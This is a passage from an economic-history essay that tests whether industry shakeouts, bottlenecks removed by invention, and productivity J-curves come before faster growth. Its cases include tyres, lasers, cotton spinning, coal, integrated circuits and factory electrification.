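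The five leading tyre companies, all of which had entered by 1906, fit the description. They received 77% of tyre makers' patents between 1901 and 1910 and 81% between 1921 and 1930, while their joint market share rose from 54% to 66%. Exit rates also fit. Among 162 producers in 1920, those that already made cord tyres were 52% less likely to leave the industry in any given year, and the largest cord producers were the least likely to leave. Size reduced the risk of exit much less for firms that made only fabric tyres.

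These differences count against a simpler explanation, that many overconfident firms entered and most learned by experience that they were unsuited to the business. If that were right, survival should depend on a firm's age and not on its technology, but even among firms that entered after 1917, cord producers were 40% less likely to leave in a given year. The differences don't prove that the cord helped firms survive, since better-managed companies may have been quicker to adopt it.

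The rush of entrants still affects how large the narrowing appears. In the five years to 1922, 249 firms entered, and more than 56% of the firms in this wave lasted less than five years. By 1929, the number of producers had fallen by 56% from its 1922 peak, but by only 22% from its level in 1917, before the rush. Much of the shakeout of the 1920s therefore reversed an expansion that was only a few years old.

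Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, compared tyres with cars, televisions and penicillin, which also had sharp shakeouts in the United States. They concluded that innovation had helped some early entrants become increasingly dominant, and that neither particular inventions nor dominant designs had triggered the exits. The same explanation fit products as different as cars and penicillin, but the four industries were selected for their severe shakeouts and cannot represent all others. Klepper also contributed to the later work on tyres, so the two studies are not independent.

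### Whether the exits helped growth

Jovanovic and Tse (2006) observe in *Creative Destruction in Industries* that industry output generally keeps rising during a shakeout, so the remaining firms and new entrants must be replacing the capacity of the firms that leave. But the exits may be only a by-product of better technology, as they may have been in the tyre industry.

In Klepper's model, narrowing can speed up progress. Competitors can copy each year's best cost reduction the following year, so costs throughout the industry fall by as much as the most successful firm cuts its own. If the leading firm grows at the expense of others, it has more reason to do research, and everybody's costs may fall faster. This effect is limited because each extra dollar of research brings a smaller saving and a firm cannot gain market share forever.

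Tyre makers received 96 patents between 1901 and 1910, 519 between 1911 and 1920, and 1,649 between 1921 and 1930. Their patenting more than tripled during the shakeout, but it had grown more than fivefold the decade before, while the number of firms was mostly rising. When individual inventors and machinery makers are included, tyre patenting levelled off after about 1915. The shakeout therefore coincided with tyre companies doing a larger share of the inventing, but there is little sign that invention accelerated overall.

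The evidence from Agarwal's products is similarly mixed. For 11 of the 20 technical products, patenting peaked while the number of producers was falling. Antibiotics patents peaked when the product was 29 years old, nine years after the number of producers did. Agarwal suggests that competition may have intensified at this stage, or that firms were patenting many small improvements because the major ones had been exhausted. Patent counts alone cannot show whether there was a surge of invention or firms were patenting the minor improvements that remained.

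Jovanovic and Tse treat the speed of progress as a cause of the shakeout's timing, reversing the usual order. Firms install a lot of equipment when an industry begins. As newer equipment improves, the price of the product falls until the old machines no longer earn enough to pay for their maintenance. The old machines then need replacing at about the same time, and some owners leave the industry instead.

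The timing depends strongly on how quickly the equipment improves. With an interest rate of 5% and annual maintenance that costs 10% of a machine's price, Jovanovic and Tse's equations imply replacement after about 27 years if technology improves by 3% a year and after about 12 years if it improves by 10%.

For eight products with suitable data, Jovanovic and Tse found that shakeouts did come earlier where prices had been falling faster. They also checked whether firms tend to leave when their equipment is old. The aircraft of American airlines that closed averaged 17 years old, against about 10 years for airlines that survived. Eight products is a small sample, and an airline in financial trouble may keep old aircraft because it cannot afford new ones. But if Jovanovic and Tse are right, industries with early shakeouts will tend to progress quickly, even if the shakeouts themselves don't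 speed up progress.

Some shakeouts have little to do with technology. In banking and air transport, for example, deregulation set off waves of mergers that reduced the number of firms. A forecaster who treated this decline as the narrow phase of a new technology would mistake its cause.

### Aircraft, lasers and nuclear reactors

The variety of designs is harder to measure than the number of firms. In 1999, Koen Frenken, Paolo Saviotti and Michel Trommetter tried to measure it for aircraft, helicopters, motorcycles and microcomputers. One of their measures was entropy, which depends on how evenly products are spread across types. Eight equally common types give an entropy of 3 bits. If one type accounts for 93% of products and the other seven for 1% each, entropy falls to about 0.6 bits, even though all eight types still exist. Their other measure, based on work by the economist Martin Weitzman,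 depends on how different the products are, so eight near-copies count for less than three very different machines.

Variety in aircraft design narrowed only from 1933 to 1942, the years of the Douglas DC-3, an all-metal, twin-engined airliner that historians often name as the dominant design of its time. Air travel grew enormously after 1945, which seems to fit the claim that narrowing precedes faster growth. But the Second World War left behind airfields, trained pilots and many surplus aircraft, any of which could explain the growth.

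Aviation also kept growing without further narrowing. After the war, jets and more specialised aircraft arrived, and manufacturers found new markets for different kinds of machine. A standard design may have helped for a time, but growth did not always depend on having one.

The American laser industry is an even clearer case of growth without narrowing. It began in 1961, and its output and number of producers both grew for about 35 years. Carbon dioxide lasers cut metal, excimer lasers treated eyes and helium-neon lasers read barcodes, so a firm that made one kind could prosper without competing with makers of the others. Each new kind also brought in new customers.

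The number of laser producers began to fall only in the late 1990s. From around 1988, semiconductor light sources had made solid-state lasers, which use crystals, cheaper and able to produce more wavelengths, so they could replace other types of laser. Buenstorf and Klepper cite a study by Ajay Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper, which found that the number of producers had fallen by half in about ten years. Output kept growing. The industry had grown for several decades before this technical advance, which came years before the exits.

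Nuclear power narrowed much earlier. Robin Cowan's 1990 history of reactor technology describes how light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core, won most of the world market from heavy-water and gas-cooled designs. The US Navy had developed them for submarines, and further government support helped them gain an early lead in power stations. Each reactor built gave engineers more experience with the design and made it more attractive to the next buyer. Cowan argues that this advantage could have locked the industry into a design that was not the best available.

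The number of firms also fell. Agarwal dates the commercial introduction of nuclear reactors to 1955 and finds that the number of American producers peaked in 1966. Electricity companies ordered many reactors over the next several years, so a forecast of growth within a few years of the peak would have seemed correct. But American companies ordered no reactors between 1978 and the end of the century, and construction slowed or stopped in many other countries.

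France gave up its own gas-cooled reactor design in favour of light-water reactors and, after the 1973 oil crisis, built dozens of them in quick succession. Standardisation probably helped, since builders could apply what they learned on one reactor to the next. But France also had a government determined to reduce oil imports and a single national electricity company that ordered the reactors. Elsewhere, rising construction costs, weaker growth in electricity demand and fear of accidents outweighed any benefit from having settled on a design.

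### The level of the product

Whether an industry has narrowed may depend on which part of the product one examines. Johann Peter Murmann and Koen Frenken made this point in 2006 by describing a complex product as a hierarchy of systems, subsystems and components. An airliner contains engines, which contain turbines, which contain blades. The design may settle at one level while firms still experiment at another. Airliners, for example, kept the single low wing of the DC-3 while jet engines replaced propellers.

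The same difficulty affects counts of firms. Klepper and Simons treated penicillin as an industry with its own shakeout. Agarwal dropped penicillin and streptomycin as separate products and counted the makers of all antibiotics together. Someone who counts only penicillin makers may see the industry shrink to a few firms while other firms are still entering to make new antibiotics. Researchers who ask whether AI methods have converged face the same choice between a narrow and a broad category.

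The choice of which part of a product counts as the dominant design can decide whether a case supports the theory. In tyres, process patents rose well before the cord carcass became standard, which contradicts the theory if the cord carcass was the dominant design. But most cars already ran on air-filled tyres by 1910, so a defender could say that the important design had settled by then and that investment in production followed, as the theory predicts. Both descriptions are accurate, so to make the theory testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which part of the product must become standard before firms will invest in specialised machinery.

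## A scarce input that holds back the rest

Anyone with a trade directory can count firms, but a shortage is harder to observe because it depends on the amount of one input relative to the others. A workshop with twenty looms and enough yarn for two makes hardly more cloth than one with two looms, and its owner gains nothing by buying another loom.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. When two inputs, a and b, substitute poorly for each other, the formula might be:

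Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

With 10 units of a and 1 of b, output is 1.82. Doubling a raises it to 1.90, while doubling b raises it to 3.33. While b is 1, output stays below 2 however large a becomes, because the term 0.5/b keeps the denominator above 0.5.

An input can become a bottleneck without becoming any rarer. In the table below, inputs a and b both start at 1. For four decades, a doubles every ten years while b stays the same. An invention then lets b double every ten years, while a stops growing.

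| Decade | a | b | Output | Growth over the decade |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1.88 | 6% |
| 5 | 16 | 2 | 3.56 | 89% |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 6.40 | 80% |
| 7 | 16 | 8 | 10.67 | 67% |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 16.00 | 50% |
| 9 | 16 | 32 | 21.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 16 | 64 | 25.60 | 20% |

Growth slows almost to nothing, jumps when the invention arrives, and then fades as input a becomes the new bottleneck. The burst mostly makes up for lost time, but someone who saw only decades three to six would conclude that a narrow phase had led to a permanent take-off. If both inputs had grown steadily from 1 to 16 over the first eight decades, output would also have reached 16, growing 41% a decade.

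In the long run, output in this formula grows only as fast as the slower-growing input. If a grows by 3% a year and b by 1%, output growth falls towards 1%. A sudden increase in b raises the growth rate for a while. For a lasting acceleration, b must keep growing faster than before, and so must any input that becomes scarce after it. That could happen if people replaced a limited input with one they could expand for a century or more, or if the invention that relieved the shortage kept improving. It could also happen if removing each bottleneck made the next one easier to remove.

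Some modern evidence suggests that unequal progress slows growth. A study by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson, summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), found that an American industry's productivity tends to grow more slowly when some of its suppliers advance much faster than others. This supports the first half of the table, but it doesn't show whether growth after a bottleneck is relieved exceeds what balanced progress would have delivered.

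### Why inventors work on the scarce part

The formula takes the growth of each input as given, but a shortage may itself attract the effort that ends it. Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, argued that imbalances between the parts of a machine or production process help explain which inventions appear and when. An imbalance gives engineers a specific, obvious problem, and they cannot get the full benefit of the last improvement until they solve it. The usual economic explanation is that firms want to cut costs, but they always want to, so this cannot explain why a particular invention came when it did or why it saved one cost and not another.

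One of his examples is high-speed steel, which stays hard when hot. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick Taylor and his associates demonstrated cutting tools made of it that removed metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, when the previous maximum for such heavy cuts was about 22. Existing lathes could neither run that fast nor withstand the strain, so toolmakers redesigned the frames, drives and controls. Some of the new gear mechanisms went well beyond what the steel required. Milling machines had the opposite problem, because they had become stronger than their cutters.

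Rosenberg called such chains of problems and solutions compulsive sequences. When a solution overshoots, it creates the next imbalance, and progress may continue for a long time without any new shortage from outside. But he observed that the size of a discovery need not match the size of the problem that prompted it. If so, a forecaster who measured the severity of a bottleneck would learn little about how much growth will follow.

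The historian Thomas Hughes called the lagging part of a technical system a reverse salient, a military term for a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, illustrates the idea with the ship's compass. Iron hulls and electric motors disturbed magnetic compasses, and longer firing ranges made the resulting errors more serious for warships. Elmer Sperry and other inventors concentrated on this problem, with money from the naval arms race. By the eve of the First World War they had introduced the gyrocompass, which depends on the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetism.

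Both historians mostly chose bottlenecks that somebody removed. Rosenberg admitted that historical examples by themselves prove nothing, and one of his footnotes describes a failure to remove one. As firearms improved, armourers had to make heavier and heavier plate. The Duke of Guise's armour of 1588 weighed over 100 pounds even without the leg pieces, and by the mid-seventeenth century most infantry wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin. Everyone knew that soldiers badly needed better protection, but no armourer found a way to provide it.

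Hughes's own research includes another bottleneck that was hard to remove. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electricity companies, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies, while Chicago had a single, cheaper system. British engineers knew how to build large networks, but the bottleneck was mainly political, and ingenuity could do little about it. Parliament had tied electricity supply to the boundaries of local government, and local authorities did not want to lose control. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) connects London's fragmented supply to slower industrial development there.

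### Spinning and weaving

The most famous compulsive sequence comes from English cotton. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord. Faster weavers needed more yarn than women with spinning wheels could supply, and the shortage led to three spinning machines: James Hargreaves's jenny in the mid-1760s, Richard Arkwright's water frame a few years later and Samuel Crompton's mule around 1779. Spinners then produced more yarn than weavers could use, so Edmund Cartwright invented the power loom, which he first patented in 1785. Rosenberg says that economic historians almost always tell this story.

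People at the time noticed a shortage of yarn. Around 1760 the Society of Arts, which gave awards for useful inventions, paid for experiments with spinning machines, according to Revolutionary Players' *Johnson, the Society of Arts and the Transformation of the Cotton Industry*. Looking back after seventy years, Baines called the shortage the great obstacle to the industry's progress before spinning machines, in *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning 1835*.

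But Kay's shuttle probably did not cause the shortage. Few Lancashire cotton weavers used it before the jenny appeared, and it offered them little because most of their cloth was narrow. The manufacturer William Radcliffe, in an account quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, dated the shuttle's introduction in his district to between 1770 and 1788, when spinners also threw out their hand wheels.

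Demand for spinners grew from the late 1740s, as sales of Lancashire cloth rose at home and in North America and West Africa, and makers of worsted (a woollen cloth) and sailcloth hired spinners in the surrounding villages. Spinners were paid more for finer yarn. Each extra step of fineness earned a Lancashire spinner about 0.75 pence a pound in the 1680s, 1 penny around 1750 and 1.25 pence in 1769. The figures are scattered, but they suggest that spinning labour had become more expensive before the machines spread.

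The rising price of cotton yarn hurt manufacturers less if they could use something else. Makers of checked cloth replaced some of their cotton yarn with cheaper linen. Makers of Blackburn greys, a plain cloth for printing, could not, because the pattern came out speckled unless half the yarn was cotton. Hargreaves worked in the district that specialised in this cloth. The case fits the production function rather well, because his labour-saving machine came from a place where one input was getting more expensive and had no good substitute.

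Yet worsted and sailcloth makers also faced rising costs in those decades, and they did not produce a comparable machine. Lewis Paul had patented a machine for spinning cotton in 1738, when there was much less pressure. The shortage may have encouraged Hargreaves, but it was not enough to bring about a spinning machine, or necessary for someone to attempt one.

The growth of cotton output did speed up in the right order. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts gave these estimates in 1985.

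| Period | Growth of cotton output per year |
|---|---:|
| 1700–1760 | 1.4% |
| 1760–1770 | 4.6% |
| 1770–1780 | 6.2% |
| 1780–1790 | 12.8% |
| 1790–1801 | 6.7% |
| 1801–1811 | 4.5% |
| 1811–1821 | 5.6% |
| 1821–1831 | 6.8% |

Growth in the 1780s looks like the burst in the arithmetic example, but it then settled at several times the old rate for decades. Removing a single bottleneck would not produce such a lasting increase.

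Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022), in *After the great inventions*, measured how much the first spinning machines contributed. A woman at a spinning wheel produced about eight hanks of yarn a day (a hank is 840 yards), and a spinner with an early 16-spindle jenny produced about 26. But workers first had to comb the cotton and form it into loose strands, and the jenny did not speed up that work. One woman had prepared cotton for three hand spinners, while each jenny may have needed its own preparer. Counting both spinners and preparers, yarn per worker only doubled, from about 94 pounds a year to 187, even though output per worker roughly tripled in spinning, the bottleneck.

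Preparation was now the slow part, and manufacturers soon brought in carding machines to do it. The mule replaced the jenny and kept improving. Between the 1790s and the early 1830s, daily output per mule worker increased almost sixfold. Maw and colleagues attribute this to 76% more spindles per mule, 39% more mules per worker and 140% more yarn per spindle. By 1850 the industry was producing about 2,919 pounds of yarn per worker per year.

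Yarn per worker was about 31 times as high in 1850 as in the days of the spinning wheel, and the early jenny accounts for a factor of two. These are rough estimates, partly because the yarn itself became finer. The original shortage of spinners can hardly explain why engineers were making mules faster in 1830, long after hand spinning had disappeared from the industry. Cheap American cotton and a large export market also helped. The end of Arkwright's patent protection could also explain the burst of the 1780s. A court ruled against his patent claims in 1785, as Columbia University Libraries' *Greening the Archive with the Samuel Oldknow Papers, 1782-1924* describes, and other manufacturers could then use his methods freely.

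The last step of the traditional sequence is the weakest. Cartwright became interested in weaving after a dinner conversation, quoted at length in O'Brien's *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global History*, in which one guest predicted that Arkwright's machines would soon make more yarn than English weavers could use. For a long time, additional hand weavers used the extra yarn. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, and some 240,000 hand weavers a few years later. When power looms spread in the 1820s, hand weavers' pay had been falling for nearly two decades, and weaving labour was cheap and plentiful rather than a bottleneck.

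### Wood, land and coal

A shortage of energy limits nearly every industry, not just one as the shortage of spinners did. Before steam power, most energy came from the land as food, fodder or firewood. The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that growth in one use of land therefore eventually took land from another.

Wrigley calculated how much woodland it would have taken to replace Britain's coal. An acre of managed woodland could yield about as much heat each year as a ton of coal, so replacing the coal burned in 1750 would have taken about 4.3 million acres, or 13% of the country. The share rose to 35% by 1800 and 150% by 1850. An economy that ran on firewood could not have grown to the size of Britain's in 1850. This supports a much stronger claim about the importance of relieving a shortage than the spinning jenny does.

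A worsening shortage did not necessarily come first. John Nef argued in 1932 that it did, and that England suffered a national timber crisis from the mid-sixteenth century. People did complain, and from 1558 Parliament restricted the felling of timber for ironworks in several areas. In the price series Nef used, firewood became nearly eight times as expensive between the late fifteenth century and the 1630s, while prices in general roughly tripled.

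Michael Flinn and George Hammersley disputed this from the 1950s onwards. Many complaints came from people with a stake in the matter, such as shipbuilders, who needed large oaks, and townspeople who blamed ironmasters for the cost of fuel. Ironmasters mostly burned charcoal from coppices, woods that regrow from the stump after each cutting, and a well-run coppice could supply a furnace indefinitely. Firewood was also too bulky to carry far overland, so one town could be desperately short while wood rotted thirty miles away. Prices from a few places may therefore be a poor guide to the whole country.

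Robert Allen's later work on prices supports a narrower version of Nef's argument. In mid-sixteenth-century London, wood and coal cost about the same per unit of heat. As the city grew, wood rose to about twice the price of coal shipped from Newcastle, and Londoners then switched to coal in large numbers. The price rise shows that a bottleneck tightened in London before the switch, but it isn't evidence of one across England.

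The timing makes it hard to connect the firewood shortage to the Industrial Revolution. British coal output rose from roughly 0.2 million tons a year in the 1560s to 3 million in 1700, 15 million in 1800 and more than 60 million in 1850. It grew about 2% a year until 1700, slightly less in the eighteenth century and nearly 3% in the first half of the nineteenth. Coal already supplied about half of the energy used in England and Wales by 1700. If scarce firewood had been the main thing holding the economy back, growth should have accelerated most in the seventeenth century.

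English productivity began to grow around 1600, but slowly. Wrigley argues that faster growth was long delayed because coal at first supplied only heat, while motion still depended on muscle, wind or water. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned heat into motion, but so wastefully that it was useful mainly at coal mines. James Watt's more efficient engine needed a much rounder cylinder than any workshop could make. He tried hammered tin and stuffed the gaps with felt and paper. Rosenberg dates the engine's commercial success from the mid-1770s, when John Wilkinson's boring mill cut cylinders accurately enough. The bottleneck had moved from fuel to motive power, and then for a time to the accuracy of cylinder boring.

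Iron went through similar steps. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, in 1709, yet most ironmasters kept using charcoal for another forty years. Charles Hyde argued in his 1977 history of the industry that they did so because coke iron cost more to make for most purposes until the 1750s, when charcoal was becoming more expensive and coke smelting cheaper. Turning the brittle iron from the furnace into workable iron still generally required charcoal until Henry Cort and others found ways to use coal. British furnaces made under 30,000 tons of iron a year around 1750, 68,000 in 1788 and about 250,000 in 1806. Growth therefore rose from a little over 2% a year to about 7% after this second need for charcoal ended.

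In the seventeenth century the Dutch Republic escaped the limits of firewood by burning peat, and it became the richest country in Europe. But peat supplied heat and not motion, and the accessible deposits were limited. Dutch growth later slowed. Relief from scarce wood could support a long boom without leading to an industrial revolution. Britain's coal lasted much longer, and engineers kept finding better ways to use it. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate that land became much less important to English production after 1760 reflects part of this change.

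### Wiring before the integrated circuit

In the 1950s, electronics engineers had trouble building circuits with many components because workers, mostly women, soldered the separate transistors, resistors and other parts together by hand. The Control Data 1604, a large computer of 1960, contained about 25,000 transistors and 100,000 diodes. Every component had at least two connections, and one bad joint could stop the machine.

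If each joint has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given month, a machine with 10,000 joints has a 90% chance of getting through the month without a failure. With 100,000 joints the chance is 37%, and with a million it is less than one in 20,000. Better transistors do not help, because engineers just use them to design machines with more joints.

In 1958 Jack Morton, a vice-president at Bell Laboratories, described this bottleneck as a "tyranny of numbers", in which manufacturers had to make, test, pack and connect each part one at a time, and every part had to work. The US armed forces had already paid for several attempts to solve the problem, including a Navy project to stack components on small ceramic wafers.

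There is also good evidence that the bottleneck was tightening. American firms made about 29 million transistors in 1957 and 128 million in 1960, and the average price of a silicon transistor fell from about $18 in 1957 to less than $3 in 1963. Hand soldering did not get cheaper nearly as fast. As in the arithmetic example, soldering became a bottleneck because transistors had become abundant. But there was no plateau, since transistor output was growing by more than 60% a year when engineers were complaining most loudly.

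Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a circuit made from a single piece of semiconductor in September 1958. A few months later, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to print the connections onto the chip as a layer of metal, which eliminated most of the soldering. Defects immediately became the next bottleneck. If a chip needs all twenty of its transistors, and each has a 90% chance of working, only 12% of chips work. Manufacturers spent the following years reducing defects, while the armed forces bought the expensive early chips. According to John Tilton's 1971 study of the industry, the average price of an integrated circuit fell from $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968, and the military share of sales fell from 100% to 37%.

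Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild, observed in 1965 that the number of components on the most advanced chips had doubled every year since 1959. He later expected a doubling every two years, and growth continued near that rate for decades. Removing the solder joints made this growth possible but cannot account for most of it. Manufacturers kept printing smaller components, and each reduction in size required new solutions in optics, chemistry and cleanliness.

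Whether the integrated circuit caused an acceleration depends on the measure. The number of components on a chip could only start growing once chips existed. The cost of computing can be compared before and after the integrated circuit, and William Nordhaus found in 2007 that the major break in its trend came around the Second World War, well before Kilby. Korzekwa's observation that computer hardware progressed smoothly across changes in technology also suggests that the integrated circuit did not cause an acceleration. It may instead have prevented a slowdown that the wiring problem would otherwise have caused. That would make it very important, but not an example of a narrow phase followed by faster growth.

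### Whether a bottleneck can always be found

Every process has some scarcest input, so historians who know that an industry took off can always find something that held it up beforehand and call that the narrow phase. Wladawsky-Berger describes how lead-acid batteries limited portable electrical devices for more than a hundred years. Nobody in 1900 could have inferred from this limit that better batteries would arrive in the 1970s or the 1990s.

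One reply is that prices can show when a shortage became worse. In the production function, when a and b are both 1, a little more of either adds the same amount to output. When a rises to 10 while b stays at 1, a little more b adds a hundred times as much as the same amount of a. If buyers pay for inputs according to what they add, the price of b rises a hundredfold relative to that of a, and its share of total spending goes from 50% to 91%. A rising price can therefore distinguish an input that is becoming a bottleneck from one that was always scarce and always had a high price. Where there is no market price, or a government fixes it, researchers can look instead at delays such as unfilled orders, idle machines or time lost to repairs.

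This test is useful because cases can fail it, as weaving in the 1820s does. London firewood passes, and so does Lancashire spinning in the 1750s and 1760s, though the evidence for spinning is thinner.

But the price of a scarce input can also rise because growth has already started, and a forecaster could then mistake a sign of faster growth for its cause. Demand for cotton cloth was already growing when spinners' pay went up, and Crafts's figures show output growing by 4.6% a year in the 1760s, when at most a handful of people owned a jenny. Growth may therefore have tightened the bottleneck in spinning.

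Prices alone also cannot identify the cases where an input became scarce but growth did not speed up. That would require listing the inputs that became much more expensive relative to others, then counting how many of the industries that used them sped up. The count would have to include the worsted makers who simply hired spinners further and further away.

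## Slumps and plateaus before productivity rises

Getting past a bottleneck can be expensive. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with electric motors around 1910 could not make full use of them without moving the machines, retraining the workers and perhaps putting up a new building. Until then, the factory might make less than before. Some economists think something similar happens to whole economies, and that a slump or plateau in measured growth is a normal early stage of a technological revolution.

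General-purpose technologies can be used in most of the economy, but they need complementary inventions and reorganisation before they raise productivity. Almost every list of them includes steam, electricity and computers.

### Inventing the complements

Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg built a growth model on this idea in 1994 and later published it as *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). In the model, a new general-purpose technology is useless until inventors have developed enough inputs that work with it. Some people therefore leave production to develop those inputs, while manufacturers carry on with the old technology, and output grows slowly or falls. Once enough of the inputs exist, manufacturers switch to the new technology and growth speeds up. The faster growth lasts until another general-purpose technology arrives and the cycle begins again.

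Suppose 100 workers make one unit each with the old technology and could make 1.5 each with a new one that takes 50 worker-years to develop. If ten workers do the development, output falls to 90 for five years and then jumps to 150. If two workers do it, output falls only to 98 but stays there for 25 years.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt objected in 1998 that research employs only about 2.5% of the workforce. Moving people into research can therefore hardly reduce national output by more than a fraction of a per cent, so a deep slump must have some larger cause.

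The slump may also be hard to see in national figures because industries do not all switch at once, so one sector's losses can coincide with another's gains. Helpman and Trajtenberg's later paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, models sectors adopting the technology one after another. This produces a series of small two-phase cycles that ends in a spell of sustained growth.

### The productivity J-curve

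In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) suggest that a larger cost of adopting a general-purpose technology is the work companies do to redesign their procedures, train their staff and adapt their software. This work is an investment because its benefits last, but national accounts record little of it.

Statisticians usually calculate the growth of total factor productivity as a remainder:

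productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

If output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital receives a third of income, productivity grows by 3 − 1.33 − 0.67 = 1%.

Unrecorded reorganisation distorts this calculation in two ways. While people are reorganising, they produce something that statisticians don't count as output, so productivity looks too low. Once the new procedures are in use, they help to produce ordinary goods, but statisticians don't count them as an input, so productivity looks too high. The net error is:

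measured growth − true growth = (k × growth of unrecorded capital) − (i × growth of unrecorded investment)

Here k is the yearly contribution of unrecorded capital and i is yearly unrecorded investment, both as shares of output. Early on, the investment grows much faster than the accumulated capital, so measured growth is too low. When the investment levels off while the capital is still growing, measured growth is too high. The error disappears once both grow at the same steady rate.

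Suppose a firm employs 100 people who each make 10 units a year, and some of them spend time reorganising the firm instead. Each person-year of reorganisation reduces that year's output by 10 units and raises output in every later year by 2 units.

| Year | People reorganising | Recorded output | Growth | Unrecorded investment | Unrecorded input |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | | 0 | 0 |
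| 2 | 5 | 950 | −5.0% | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 910 | −4.2% | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 980 | +7.7% | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,040 | +6.1% | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 0 | 1,040 | 0% | 0 | 40 |

Recorded output per worker falls by 9% and then rises by 14% in two years, which gives the J shape. But the firm's true productivity never changed, because recorded output plus the unrecorded investment, minus the unrecorded input, is 1,000 in every year.

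The example also shows that a J-curve does not by itself produce a lasting acceleration. Growth is fast for two years and then stops. For growth to stay faster, the technology must keep improving or companies must keep finding new uses for it, and the earlier dip does not show whether they will.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate unrecorded investment from companies' stock market values. If investors value a company at $10 for each dollar of software on its books, the other $9 may reflect the cost of installing the software and the skills and procedures that go with it. For research and development, they find that each dollar of accumulated spending is associated with two to three dollars of market value. Counting the unrecorded part hardly changes measured productivity growth. Companies have invested in research at a fairly steady pace for decades, so the error from leaving investment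 out of output cancels the error from leaving the resulting capital out of inputs. A J-curve therefore requires unrecorded investment to be both large and growing quickly.

### Electric motors in American factories

Electrification is the usual example. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors accounted for less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach about half.

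Productivity followed a similar timetable. For about three decades, American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major manufacturing groups, which suggests a common cause.

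In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Many of the first factories to electrify used motors to turn sections of the old shafting, an arrangement engineers called group drive. This saved some energy, but energy was only 0.5% to 3% of production costs. The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one section for repairs without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, also considers the extra output from each unit of capital and labour more important than the energy saved. A 1934 estimate put the cost of moving materials at over 20% of an average factory's wage bill, so a better layout could save far more than cheaper power.

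Electrification sped up only slightly after 1919. Electricity's share of factory power rose by a little over two percentage points a year in the two decades before then, and by a little under three in the decade after, when it went from just over 50% to nearly 80%. But productivity growth rose at least fivefold. If electricity was responsible, it must have been because factories began to use it differently, and David and Wright do place the switch from group drive to unit drive in the 1920s.

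Electricity was probably not the only cause. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites studies that attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to electrification. Even if electrification accounted for half, other causes contributed more than 2.5% a year, well over twice the earlier growth rate. One possible cause is the end of mass immigration from Europe, brought about first by the war and then by laws passed in 1921 and 1924. Relative to general prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers had more reason to economise on labour, and workers changed jobs less often.

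The plateau before 1919 is harder to explain with a J-curve. If less than 5% of factory power was electric in 1899, few owners can have been reorganising their factories around it, and the cost of reorganising can hardly have held back all of manufacturing. David and Wright explain the slow adoption more simply. Factories built for steam or water power still worked, and scrapping them was not profitable. Electricity from regional utilities also did not become much cheaper until after 1914–17.

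Damron's records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina support this. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills with a water wheel were less likely to electrify than mills with a steam engine. Mills owned by corporations, which could raise money more easily, were more likely to electrify than those owned by individuals or partnerships. A hydroelectric plant also made electrification more likely, but only for mills within 30 kilometres.

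Mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to mills that did not. Damron compared the same mills over time, so the result does not just reflect better mills choosing electricity. An average over all the years after electrification could still hide a short initial dip. But most mills gained nothing from electricity in 1905 mainly because they had not adopted it. Slow adoption can produce a plateau even if no mill loses output, and the delay does not make later growth faster.

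Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes a productivity slump in the first 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. Productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year in that period, then twice as fast for ten years from 1915. A low growth rate is a plateau rather than a slump. Showing that the new technologies caused a slump would require evidence that growth would have been higher without them.

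### Steam engines

Steam took even longer than electricity to raise productivity. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), Nicholas Crafts estimated steam's contribution to British growth by adding the effect of extra steam-engine capital per worker to the productivity gained as the engines became better and cheaper to run.

Together these added only about 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker before 1830. The contribution rose to about 0.2 points between 1830 and 1850 and 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, then fell to about 0.3 points until 1910. Steam therefore had its largest effect roughly a century after James Watt's engine of 1769. Crafts attributes the delay to the engines, which burned too much coal to be worth installing in most places until high-pressure designs spread after 1850.

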